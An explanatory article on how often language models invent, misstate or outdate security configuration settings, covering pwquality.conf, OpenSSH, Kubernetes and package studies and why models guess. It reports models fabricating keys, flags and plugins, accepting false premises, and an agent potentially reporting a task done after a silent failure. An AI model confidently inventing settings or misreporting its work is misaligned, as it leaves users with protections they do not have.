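# How reliable is security configuration advice written by language models?

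## What is security configuration advice, and what happens when it is wrong?

Security configuration advice is guidance on how to set up software so that it is harder to attack. Someone setting up a server's login service or a cloud account's access controls has to decide, for example, how long passwords must be, who may log in from outside, and which files the public can read. Administrators have long relied on manuals, hardening guides and each other for answers. Many now ask a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to requests. The reply often contains lines to paste into a file or a command to run.

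### Settings, defaults and schemas

A *setting* is any configuration key, command-line flag or value that changes how a program behaves. A *configuration key* is a named entry in a configuration file. In `pwquality.conf`, which holds the password rules on many Linux systems, the line `minlen = 14` sets a minimum password length by giving the key `minlen` the value 14. A *flag* is an option the user types after a command, such as `--force`.

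When the user doesn't choose a value for a setting, the program uses a *default*. For example, OpenSSH, which most Linux administrators use to log in to remote machines, has a server setting named PasswordAuthentication. According to the manual page, *sshd_config(5)*, the default is "yes", so the server lets people log in with passwords unless its owner changes the setting.

A *schema* is a machine-readable list of the keys and value types that a program accepts. OSBuild's *Configure libpwquality*, part of the documentation for a tool that builds operating system images, gives a short example. Its schema for the password file requires minlen to be a whole number and allows no unlisted keys.

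*Infrastructure as code* means files that describe servers, networks and permissions so that a tool such as Terraform can build them. A Terraform file might declare a storage area in a cloud account and then block public access to it. If the setting that blocks access is missing or wrong, Terraform repeats the mistake every time someone builds from the file.

A *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in January 2021 has no record of a configuration key that a tool first accepted that May, unless someone supplies newer documentation with the question. An *agent* is a language model that runs commands and edits files itself. When a user asks for a safer login service, an agent can rewrite several lines of the configuration file and restart the service before anyone has read the changes.

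### Invented, outdated and insecure settings

An *invented setting* is one that a model names but that has never existed in the tool. The term also covers values the tool has never accepted, such as a word where it requires a number. An *outdated setting* was once correct, but the developers have since renamed it, removed it or changed its effect. An *insecure setting* is valid and takes effect but leaves the system more exposed than it needs to be. Leaving out a needed line has the same result, so it counts as the same error.

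One answer can contain all three. Suppose a user wants passwords of at least fourteen characters, with two punctuation marks, that differ clearly from the previous password. A model might reply with these lines, which are a made-up illustration:

```
minlen = 14
minspecial = 2
enforcing = 0
# difok left out: the default of 5 is strict enough
```

The `minlen` line is right, but the key `minspecial` does not exist. The user needs `ocredit = -2` to require two characters that are neither letters nor digits, according to Arch Linux's *PWQUALITY.CONF(5)*, a recent manual page for the file.

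The comment about difok is outdated. That key sets how many characters of the new password must be absent from the old one. Debian's copy of the manual from November 2011, *PWQUALITY.CONF(5)*, gives the default as 5, and the recent manual gives it as 1. The developers changed the default in release 1.3.0 of libpwquality, the library that reads the file, according to its *NEWS*.

The line `enforcing = 0` is a real, current setting, and it is the most damaging of the four. It makes the system warn about a weak password but still accept it, so a user who pastes in this reply has no enforced password policy.

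### What programs do with a bad line

The harm from a wrong setting depends heavily on how the program reacts. A loud failure stops the program or shows the user an error. A *silent failure* raises no error, so the user believes the setting works. When a program skips a line, the default usually stays in force. The harm is then the difference between the protection the user wanted and the protection the default gives, which can range from nothing to everything the setting was meant to add.

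The OpenSSH server stops with an error if its configuration contains an invented keyword. It looks up each keyword in a table of all the keywords it knows, found in OpenBSD's *servconf.c*, and if there is no match it reports "Bad configuration option" with the file name and line number. Simplified Guide, a website of Linux instructions, shows that a check of a file containing the fictitious keyword NotARealDirective ends with "terminating, 1 bad configuration options". This behaviour is long-standing, as Schroder (2007), in *Linux Networking Cookbook*, printed nearly the same output for the misspelling "Porotocol".

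Strictness can lock out an administrator who restarts the service on a distant machine with a bad configuration file. In *sshd -t to test configuration file syntax?*, Savola (2001) complained to the OpenSSH developers that keywords changed between releases and that a server with an old file would not start. Savola proposed a test option, `-t`, which OpenSSH now has. It checks the file without starting the service, so an administrator can find the bad line while the service is still running with the old configuration.

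The same table still includes old keywords, which keeps old files working. It marks UsePrivilegeSeparation as deprecated and Protocol as a keyword to ignore, and it treats ChallengeResponseAuthentication as another name for KbdInteractiveAuthentication. Unix Tutorial's *Check Config Before Restarting SSH Daemon* shows the notice that the test option prints for one deprecated keyword. Old keywords can also mislead. The table makes DSAAuthentication an alias for PubkeyAuthentication, so the line `DSAAuthentication no` turns off all public key login, though it appears to turn off only one obsolete type of key.

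A valid keyword can fail silently too. For most keywords, the OpenSSH server uses the first value it finds. If a file already contains `PasswordAuthentication yes` and a model recommends adding `PasswordAuthentication no` at the end, the new line has no effect. The `-t` check still passes because both lines are valid. To see the mistake, the administrator needs the `-T` option, which prints the configuration in effect, according to OpenBSD's *sshd.8*. Even `-T` does not reveal every mistake. For ChrootDirectory, a setting that confines users to one part of the file system, the manual warns that "Misconfiguration can lead to unsafe environments which sshd(8) cannot detect."

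Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines, lets whoever submits a configuration file choose among three levels of field validation. Under "strict", the server rejects a file with an unknown field. Under "warn", it drops the field, accepts the rest and returns a warning. Under "ignore", it does the same without the warning. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, uses the strict level unless the user chooses another. A script that sends the file directly to the server gets the warn level by default and may well discard the warning.

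OpenClaw is a program that connects agents to chat services such as WhatsApp. Its gateway is the process that runs continuously and handles the connections. As of November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the gateway won't start if the configuration file contains an unknown key, a malformed type or an invalid value. Only diagnostic commands work until someone repairs the file. If there is no file, OpenClaw starts with what its documentation calls safe defaults.

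The same mistake is harder to notice when the gateway is already running. OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks* says that a running gateway skips an invalid edit, logs this and keeps its previous settings. If a user follows a model's advice and adds a misspelt key to stop strangers from messaging the bot, the bot keeps answering under the old access rules. Unless the user reads the log, the error stays hidden until the next restart, when the gateway fails to start. OpenClaw treats old keys differently, replacing those with known successors at startup if the file is of an eligible kind and the whole result validates.

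A log message is a weak warning about a problem with a password rule, because few people check the log after changing one. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Invalid parsing pam_pwquality module parameters* (2013) describes a case in which an administrator had set `minclass=4`, a valid option that requires four kinds of character. Because of a bug, the password module treated the option as unknown and wrote "unknown or broken option" to the system log. The maintainer, Tomas Mraz, wondered in his reply why nobody had noticed "such dire bug" earlier.

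These differences matter more when an agent does the editing. An agent that restarts OpenSSH with an invented keyword gets an error with a line number and can try again. If a different program skips the invented keyword, the agent gets no error and may tell the user that the job is done.

### The password file, step by step

On Linux, login programs share a framework called PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules). When a user changes a password, the PAM module pam_pwquality checks the new password against the rules in pwquality.conf. In *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) had several language models turn written password policies into pwquality.conf files. They counted the models' mistakes and tested what the module does with a faulty file.

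A correct file might have two lines, `minlen = 14` and `difok = 2`. These require the user to choose a password of at least fourteen characters, at least two of which are not in the old password.

Vaidya and colleagues give the example of an invented key, check_userpass, which the module ignored while enforcing the valid keys around it. They conclude that adding a few invented keys to a file of correct ones doesn't change how the file works, so they leave invented keys out of their accuracy score.

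That holds for the file, but the person who asked for it still loses something if the protection they wanted depended on the invented key. If check_userpass was supposed to reject passwords that contain the user name, nothing is lost, because a real key, usercheck, does this and is on by default. The invented minspecial from the earlier illustration does cause a loss, because the real key, ocredit, defaults to 0, which requires no punctuation. The user asked for two punctuation marks, sees a line that appears to require them, gets no error and has no such rule. The scoring by Vaidya and colleagues does register this kind of loss, since it counts an absent key as set to its default and compares that with the correct file.

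The file could instead contain only real keys but give one an invalid value, such as the word "fourteen" for minlen. Vaidya and colleagues tested a text value like this. At the first attempt to change a password, the module returned "Authentication token manipulation error" and left the old password in place. At the next attempt, it accepted a new password under its built-in defaults and ignored the whole file. In their test, difok went back from 2 to 1, even though the difok line was valid. With the defaults in the recent manual, the minimum length in the example would drop from fourteen to eight.

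So a bad value for a real key disables the entire policy, whereas a key that has never existed affects only its own line. The error also appears only once, and the message does not mention pwquality.conf or minlen. If the user tries again, the password change works.

The manual page gives no rule for unknown keys or invalid values, so both results rest on the tests by Vaidya and colleagues, and another release of the library may behave differently. Their background section also lists outdated keys among the things that make the module fall back on its defaults, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it skips unknown keys.

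A punctuation error can do as much damage as a wrong value. A Cohere model tested in the paper sometimes wrote `minlen 8` instead of `minlen=8`. For one policy, it left out equals signs in three of five files, and according to the paper, the system would not have enforced the policy at all in those three cases. Meta's Llama 3 grouped the keys under headings in square brackets, which are not part of the file's simple "name = value" format.

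Even the spaces around an equals sign have mattered in advice that people wrote without a language model. Krátký (2015), in *Wrong syntax in pwquality.conf*, passed on a complaint from a reader of the security guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, a commercial version of Linux. The guide recommended four lines, including `minlen=8` and `minclass=4`. The reader, Nils Ratusznik, tested them and found that they had no effect unless there was a space on each side of the equals sign.

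Bailey (2015), in *Brittle configuration file for pam_pwquality*, asked the developers to fix the software as well as the guide. Mraz explained that newer versions of the library accepted any number of spaces around the equals sign, including none, while Red Hat's version 7 needed at least one on each side. Red Hat released the fix on April 10, 2018. Two weeks later, Cushman (2018), in *pwquality.conf Whitespace*, reported to a mailing list that `minlen=14` did nothing and `minlen = 14` worked, although the manual page described the spaces as irrelevant. Cushman's machine still had the last package revision before the fix.

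A language model could hardly have given better advice than the guide. The line `minlen=14` matches the manual and Red Hat's published example, but it gave no protection on those machines. So whether a setting is right can depend on the exact revision of the software, which users seldom mention when they ask.

The correct file for a setting can also depend on the software version. The option enforce_for_root enforces the password rules for root, the administrator account, which can otherwise choose a weak password despite the warning. In January 2018, a Red Hat user, ralford, pointed out in *Add more options to pwquality.conf via rebase to 1.4.4* that administrators had to put this option and two others into several PAM files, and asked for support in pwquality.conf. Release 1.4.1 of the library added this support, and Red Hat delivered it in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.4 in May 2021. Advice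 to put enforce_for_root in pwquality.conf is therefore correct for 8.4 but wrong for 8.3, so it needs to state the version.

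## How often do models invent settings that do not exist?

Published rates of invention range from about 2% to 96%, mostly because researchers counted different things and questioned the models in different ways. Only two of the studies below looked at configuration keys or flags that models made up unprompted. The rest counted things that resemble settings to varying degrees, such as build plugins, network addresses and software packages.

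### Keys and flags

Of these studies, only the 2025 password study by Vaidya and colleagues counts invented configuration keys. They asked seven models for five pwquality.conf files per policy. Their program compares the files for a policy two at a time, counts the keys that are not on its list of real keys, and halves the total to get an average per file. For example, if one file contains the invented keys minspecial and check_userpass and the other contains only check_userpass, the total is three and the average is 1.5 invented keys per file.

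OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini each averaged less than one invented key per file. Cohere's model averaged the most. Bloom, an open model, invented none because it returned only blank files. Adding a link to the official manual page lowered the count for some models and raised it for others, including o3-mini.

These averages are not error rates, because one invented key among three lines counts the same as one among fifteen, even though it is a worse result. The program also does not count invented values for real keys, although the paper's definition of hallucination includes wrong values.

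The content of the policy also affected how many keys models invented. One policy described the defaults in plain English. Another was long and wordy, and pwquality.conf could enforce only two of its rules, both already the default. A blank file would have been a correct answer to either policy. Most models still invented keys, and they tended to invent more for the wordy policy, where Llama 3 did worst. DeepSeek's model invented none for the policy that described the defaults. Real requests often include things a tool can't do, so a model's average depends on how many such requests a test contains.

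The best evidence on flags concerns Kali Linux, a version of Linux with more than 2,000 packages of security tools. In *KaliBench*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could turn a plain-English request into the right command. They had Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, use each tool's official documentation to write 10 to 13 requests with matching commands. When they first inspected the output by hand, more than half of the commands contained an invented or misspelt flag, such as `--silent` for `--silence`. A misspelt flag counts as an invented setting because the tool has never accepted it.

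That figure is startling for a model working from the manuals. It comes from an initial inspection, not a controlled test, and asking for a dozen different commands per tool pushes a model towards obscure flags. But the rejection rate was also high in a later check, when a language model compared every command with the documentation and rejected 53.8% of them. Some of the rejected commands used real flags but did not do what the request asked.

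After more checks, including running the commands, Li and colleagues kept 5,000 requests as a test. They gave newer models each request without documentation or a hint about which tool to use. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote exactly the right command for 61.8% of the requests it answered, and Claude Opus 5 for 59.9%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 55.8%. Claude Opus 5 answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests, probably because of safety restrictions on hacking tools. Its score falls to 44.0% if unanswered requests count as wrong.

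A command with an invented flag can't match the correct command, so these scores show that at most about 38% of GPT-5.6-Sol's commands had invented flags. The true share is very likely lower, because a command also fails if the model picks another tool, leaves out a flag or gives a flag the wrong value.

Results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest that many of the errors are in flags. In one version of the test, the models saw a list of 20 tools that included the right one. They chose the right tool 95.2% of the time on average, but their average score for flag names was only 48.7 out of 100. Both missing and wrong flags lower that score. Li and colleagues found that different models invented flags in similar ways. If a flag had only a short form, models made up a long one. They also confused singular and plural, as in `--symlink` for `--symlinks`, and put dashes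 in front of plain arguments.

### When the question supplies or demands a name

Sometimes the user asks how to use a setting that does not exist, perhaps after seeing it in a forum post or an earlier chat. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested this by putting 270 impossible programming requests to 17 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. Some requests were impossible in theory, and others named a package, flag or software version that does not exist.

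One request was to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, supposedly a flag that makes the Rust compiler produce a hardened program. There is no such flag, but 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B said the flag was unstable and needed a pre-release version of the compiler. It gave the commands to install that version and a table of symptoms and fixes.

Across all 270 requests, 54% of responses contained made-up content and 31% were refusals. Most of the others corrected the problem without comment, for example by using the real package behind a misspelt name. Larger models did better, but not by much when the request named something plausible that does not exist. For those requests, including the ones about flags, the rate of made-up content was 88% among models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 61% among those with at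 least 80 billion. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

The 54% is how often models accept a false premise, and it is weak evidence of how often they would invent a compiler flag on their own. Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 nearly identical requests that could be met, for instance because they named a real package instead of a fictional one. Only 5% of the responses to those contained an invention. So a user who pastes in a dubious setting and asks how to enable it runs a much higher risk of getting an invented answer than one who describes the goal.

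Models also invent more names when the prompt demands one. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) put the same coding questions to models in several ways. When GPT-4o-mini answered the original questions, 8.36% of the Python packages it recommended did not exist, compared with 37.09% when the prompt told it to provide a package. Someone who asks "which setting turns this off?" is also demanding a name, even if the tool has no such setting, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison for settings.

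Li and Gao's worst results came from build configuration files. GitHub Actions automatically builds and tests software by following a file the developer writes. That file can call plugins, which are ready-made steps stored on GitHub, by account name, plugin name and usually version. A plugin line is a value in a configuration file, so it is closer to a setting than a package name in a program is.

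Li and Gao turned 20,010 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into requests for a complete GitHub Actions file, then looked up each plugin the models recommended on GitHub. They could not find 70.29% of the plugins recommended by GPT-4o-mini or 95.95% of those recommended by Llama-3.1-sonar, Perplexity's customised version of Meta's Llama. The rates for GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8b fell in between. Llama-3.1-8b recommended 26 plugins from k8s-github-actions, an account that does not exist.

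Invented versions of real plugins were much rarer. GPT-4o-mini had the fewest missing plugins but the highest rate of invented versions, at 9.12%. Llama-3.1-8b had the lowest rate, at 2.22%.

Several things probably inflate the plugin figures. The percentages seem to count each distinct plugin once. If so, a real plugin that appears in thousands of files counts the same as an invented one that appears in a single file. Li and Gao also took some questions about other build services, such as Jenkins, and replaced the service's name with GitHub Actions, so a model may have suggested a plugin for something that GitHub Actions handles differently. Some missing plugins may once have existed, which would make them outdated rather than invented. All four models were also small or old even in 2025. The result is good evidence that those models were unreliable on plugin names, but it doesn't mean that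 seven in ten lines of a typical build file were wrong.

A missing plugin is at least easy to notice, because the build stops when GitHub can't download it. But the build won't stop for that reason if an attacker has taken over the account named in the file and put a plugin there. Depending on the model, between 15% and 35% of the accounts that the missing plugins pointed to were open to such a takeover.

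### Invented protections and misplaced addresses

Security advice often comes as a checklist rather than a configuration file that a program could check. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data even from the computer's operating system. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are examples. Their protection depends on firmware, patches and operating system options, so an administrator might well ask a model which ones to apply.

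Mukherjee (2026), in *Red-Teaming Claude Opus and ChatGPT-based Security Advisors for Trusted Execution Environments*, tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as security advisors in February 2026. The test, TEE-RedBench, has 208 prompts. Each model answered five wordings of every prompt, five times per wording. Annotators who did not know which model had written an answer marked its failures. One type of failure, "mitigation hallucination", covers protection mechanisms that the model made up. These can be patches, features, configuration options or entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

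Mukherjee describes non-existent "SGX settings" as a common failure when a team asks for a hardening checklist to copy into its procedures, but names none of these settings and gives no separate rate for them. The overall failure rate was 17% of prompts for ChatGPT and 14% for Claude. A prompt counts as a failure if even one of its 25 answers is bad, and the rate also includes other mistakes, such as overstating what an enclave protects against. On the prompts about mitigations and hardening, the rate of wrong answers that showed no sign of doubt was 2% for ChatGPT and 8% for Claude.

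The paper's figures on shared failures imply that Claude invented mitigations on roughly four or five times as many prompts as ChatGPT. Claude invented a mitigation on 9% of the prompts where ChatGPT did, while ChatGPT invented one on only 2% of the prompts where Claude did. Both percentages count the prompts where both models invented one, so the difference between them comes from Claude's larger total. The margins of error are wide, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to eleven.

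*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, July 2026) used a narrower definition of invention. It studied 27 open-weight models from older families such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote rules for Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system that watches network traffic and raises an alert when something matches a rule. Each prompt described a network and the known vulnerabilities of its machines, and some also included proof-of-concept exploits, which are sample programs that show how an attack works.

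The share of rules containing invented content rose from 2.81% without the exploits to 12.91% with them. Di Filippo and colleagues counted a rule if it contained an IP address that was not in the prompt, apart from standard placeholders, or if its description referred to a vulnerability or exploit that the prompt neither contained nor implied. Most cases involved invented IP addresses.

Di Filippo and colleagues suspect that models copied some of these addresses from the sample exploits rather than inventing them. The harm to the user is much the same. An unknown address is still a valid value, so Snort can load the rule without an error. But if the rule watches for traffic to a machine that isn't on the network, it will never raise an alert.

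The study did not count invented Snort options, which would be the closest equivalent to invented keys. Its nearest measure is how many rules Snort accepted, which was only 1,863 of 2,871 (about 65%) even after automatic attempts at correction. An invented option would cause a rejection, but so would a misplaced bracket. Adding the exploits raised the average share of accepted rules from 67% to 75%, but it also made invented content more than four times as common. A file that passes a syntax check can therefore contain more inventions than one that fails.

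### Package names as a stand-in

Researchers have measured invented package names far more thoroughly than invented settings. A package is reusable code that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The best-known figures come from Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Across 576,000 code samples, about 19.7% of the recommended package names did not exist.

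In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the original study's prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names they mentioned did not exist. In the original study, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, had a rate of 4.80%, so the gap between the two groups has closed. The best result has not improved, since GPT-4 Turbo reached 3.59% in the original study.

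Churilov's corrections show how much the measured rate of invention depends on the reference list. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, which lacked anything registered later. They also counted some correct code as invention, because the name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. When Churilov checked every candidate name against the live registries in November 2026, each model's rate fell by about a fifth. Of 127 names that all five models had supposedly invented, 26 were correct import statements.

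Settings are harder to check than packages. A researcher can look up a package in a registry, but a configuration key such as `enforce_for_root` is valid only in particular versions and files. Counting invented keys therefore requires a separate list of valid keys for every release of every tool.

Training data may also cover packages better than settings. A popular package name appears in the code of many programs, while an obscure flag may appear only in one manual page and a few forum posts. Models may therefore invent flags more often than packages. The results from Kali Linux are consistent with this, but no study has compared the two rates in the same models.

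An invented configuration key is more likely to go unnoticed than an invented package, but it is less useful to an attacker. If a package does not exist, the installation fails and the developer finds out. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Nobody can register a missing configuration key in this way, but many programs skip unknown keys without an error.

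### What nobody has measured, and why the rates cannot be averaged

The newest figures for configuration keys come from Vaidya and colleagues and cover models from 2025 and earlier. The newest models with any relevant result are GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, but those results measure how often the models got the whole command right, not how often they invented a flag. No published study appears to give an invention rate for the strongest models of December 2026.

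There seem to be no counts of invented settings for many tools, including the OpenSSH server, Kubernetes and OpenClaw. Vaidya and colleagues name the OpenSSH server's configuration file as a candidate for later work. Studies of Terraform files usually report how many files pass validation, which doesn't separate invented settings from other mistakes.

Most of these tests took a model's first answer, so they do not cover agents, which can read a tool's help text, run the command and react to the error. Li and colleagues did include one agent, Codex, but scored only the final command it submitted, so their result excludes any invented flags it tried and discarded.

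It is tempting to fill these gaps with an average of the existing rates, but they measure different things. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted programming and ran into the same problem. They found that research in the field differs in its terms, its assumptions about threats and its methods of evaluation. The studies of invention do not even share a unit:

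| Study | What counts as invented | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | A key that is not in the manual | Average number per file |
| Li and colleagues, first inspection | An invented or misspelt option | Share of commands |
| Dasu and colleagues | Made-up content in reply to an impossible request | Share of responses |
| Li and Gao | A plugin that GitHub cannot find | Share of plugins |
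| Di Filippo and colleagues | An address, vulnerability or exploit with no basis in the prompt | Share of rules |
| Churilov | A package that did not exist when the model named it | Share of package mentions, or of answers |

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In Churilov's data, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages of the five models as a share of package mentions (5.02%), but the lowest as a share of all answers (2.15%). This is mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer with no code can't contain an invented package.

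The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. Dasu and colleagues found made-up content in 64% of responses when the user asked for an example for internal documentation, but in 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. This 21-point gap is far larger than the differences among Churilov's five models.

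## Why do invented settings look right?

Invented settings look right because models build them from real naming patterns. Experiments show that models invent settings more often when the real name is rare in their training text or when the user asks for a feature that doesn't exist. Models may also mix up the options of similar tools, but the evidence is limited. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collects many other proposed causes from 60 papers, including vague prompts and poor training code, but doesn't test how much each one contributes.

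These causes don't explain why a model gives an answer when it could respond with "I don't know". The best-known explanation is a 2025 mathematical argument about how developers train and grade models.

### Names built from a pattern

Developers name settings by convention. In pwquality.conf, the invented key `minspecial` fits with the real keys `minlen` and `minclass`, while `ocredit`, the real key for requiring special characters, does not. A language model writes text in small pieces, each likely given the text before it, and a word for the thing being counted is likely to follow `min`. This process doesn't check whether a program accepts the finished name.

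In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete calls to functions that control Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. One task included the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment". Google's CodeGemma-7B wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, the first four words of the comment joined with underscores. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Without the documentation, a reader would have little reason to prefer the real name.

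Invented names also recur, unlike random errors. In a study of package names, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented packages reappeared every time. Churilov found 104 package names that all five of the newer models invented. By contrast, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that the newer models it tested mostly made one-off mistakes. The repeats could come from common naming habits or from a wrong name that appears in several models' training text.

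### Options from similar tools

Similar tools have similar options, so a model can suggest an option for one tool that belongs to another. Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to use dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. The model replied with an installation command and three configuration options, `path`, `encoding` and `debug`. All three are real options of dotenv, an existing package that does the same job.

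Models can also suggest a package name that belongs to a different programming language. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which a user wanted Python packages for working with a weather centre's tools. Llama-3.1-8B suggested some real packages along with `ecmwfr`, which is a package for R and does not exist in Python.

The same mistake is easy to make with Linux password settings. `PASS_MAX_DAYS` sets the maximum age of a password, but it belongs in login.defs and does nothing in pwquality.conf. Vaidya and colleagues mention that a model's files might be inconsistent on this key, but they do not trace where the invented keys in their tests came from.

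The largest attempt to count such borrowing is not reliable. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) extracted 48,494 package references from Rust programs that models had written, and classed 22% as invented. Excluding parts of Rust's standard library, 39% of the invented names that appeared more than ten times also appeared in other languages or platforms. Of all the invented names, 86% were within five character changes of a real package's name.

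However, the names counted as invented include `httpresponse` and `myenum`, which look like types that a program defines or imports, so the code around them may have been correct. Rust's registry is also so large that almost any short name is a few changes away from a real one. Nobody seems to have studied whether models blend settings from different configuration tools, so blending remains a plausible cause supported by a few good examples.

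### Rare names

The evidence on rarity is stronger. Jain and colleagues counted how often each cloud function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. GPT-4o wrote a valid call in 94% of tasks when the function appeared more than 100 times, but in only 39% when it appeared ten times or fewer. Just over half of the failures on rare functions were calls to functions that do not exist, or about a third of all its answers about rare functions.

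Jain and colleagues also put the right function's specification into the prompt of a small model, StarCoder2-3B, and its share of valid calls rose from 42% to 87%. This is stronger evidence that missing knowledge causes invalid calls than the correlation alone, because rare functions might also be newer or have odder names.

*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested an extreme case of rarity: functions from a Huawei internal project, which were presumably absent from the models' training text. Four small models invented 85% of their calls to these functions, compared with 13% for public libraries. All these models are old, and newer ones probably do better on any given function, but there will always be some configuration keys that hardly anyone has written about.

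### Requests for features that do not exist

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes "induced" inventions, where the user has asked for something fictional by name, from "natural" ones. When Dasu and colleagues wrote nearly identical requests without the false premise, models seldom invented anything, so the premise itself causes the induced inventions.

Models were far more likely to accept a non-existent package if its name looked right. They accepted misspelt names of real packages 14% of the time, compared with 94% for well-formed names of fictional JavaScript packages. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate of invention in the study, described the non-existent package @secure-io/sanitize as a Microsoft product.

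### The argument about rare facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why a model would produce plausible falsehoods even if all its training text were true. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text.

Their argument begins with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this indirectly, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that often misjudges false statements as valid is giving them a lot of probability, so it will sometimes write them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

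error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. To find δ, take all the statements that the model rates above the threshold. Then compare how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Birthdays are the paper's main example. Suppose a training text has ten statements about birthdays: five about one celebrity, three about another, and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the "singleton rate" is 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how likely the next question is to be about someone who is not in the text, whose birthday the model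 can only guess.

Ten statements are far too few for the formal theorem, which says that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so with 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ. If δ is close to zero, the model gets at least about 18% of answers wrong.

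The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in it. Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that invention is inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise returns "I don't know" never invents anything, but it is not a calibrated imitation of its training text.

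A later theory paper, *Innovation* (2026), examines the 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala on which this one builds, and offers new bounds. It points out that, without a further assumption about probabilities, the 2024 bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. This criticism concerns the 2024 formula, since the 2025 version has different correction terms.

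### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent answers after this stage because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so it scores higher if it always guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

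They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and basing the scoring on it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2 by mistake). Suppose a model is 60% sure that a key called `minspecial` exists. Writing the key has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say that it doesn't know. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so it should answer. At 75%, both options have an expected score of 0.

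OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The usual way of grading, which counts only right answers, favours o4-mini over gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini guesses more. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56. This doesn't prove that grading made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under both scoring rules, which would test this directly.

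### Do configuration keys behave like birthdays?

The theorem about random facts applies only partly to configuration keys, because it does not cover keys that follow a pattern. In pwquality.conf, the keys `dcredit`, `ucredit` and `lcredit` deal with digits, upper-case letters and lower-case letters. A model that had seen these three could work out `ocredit`, for other characters, without ever having seen it, whereas nobody can work out a birthday from three other birthdays. For keys that follow a pattern, the error rate can therefore be lower than the singleton rate.

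The theorem's minimum error rate also depends on the number of plausible wrong answers, m. If a setting has only ten plausible wrong names, the correction 2/m is 0.2. That cancels a singleton rate of 20%, so the theorem no longer implies that the model must make any errors.

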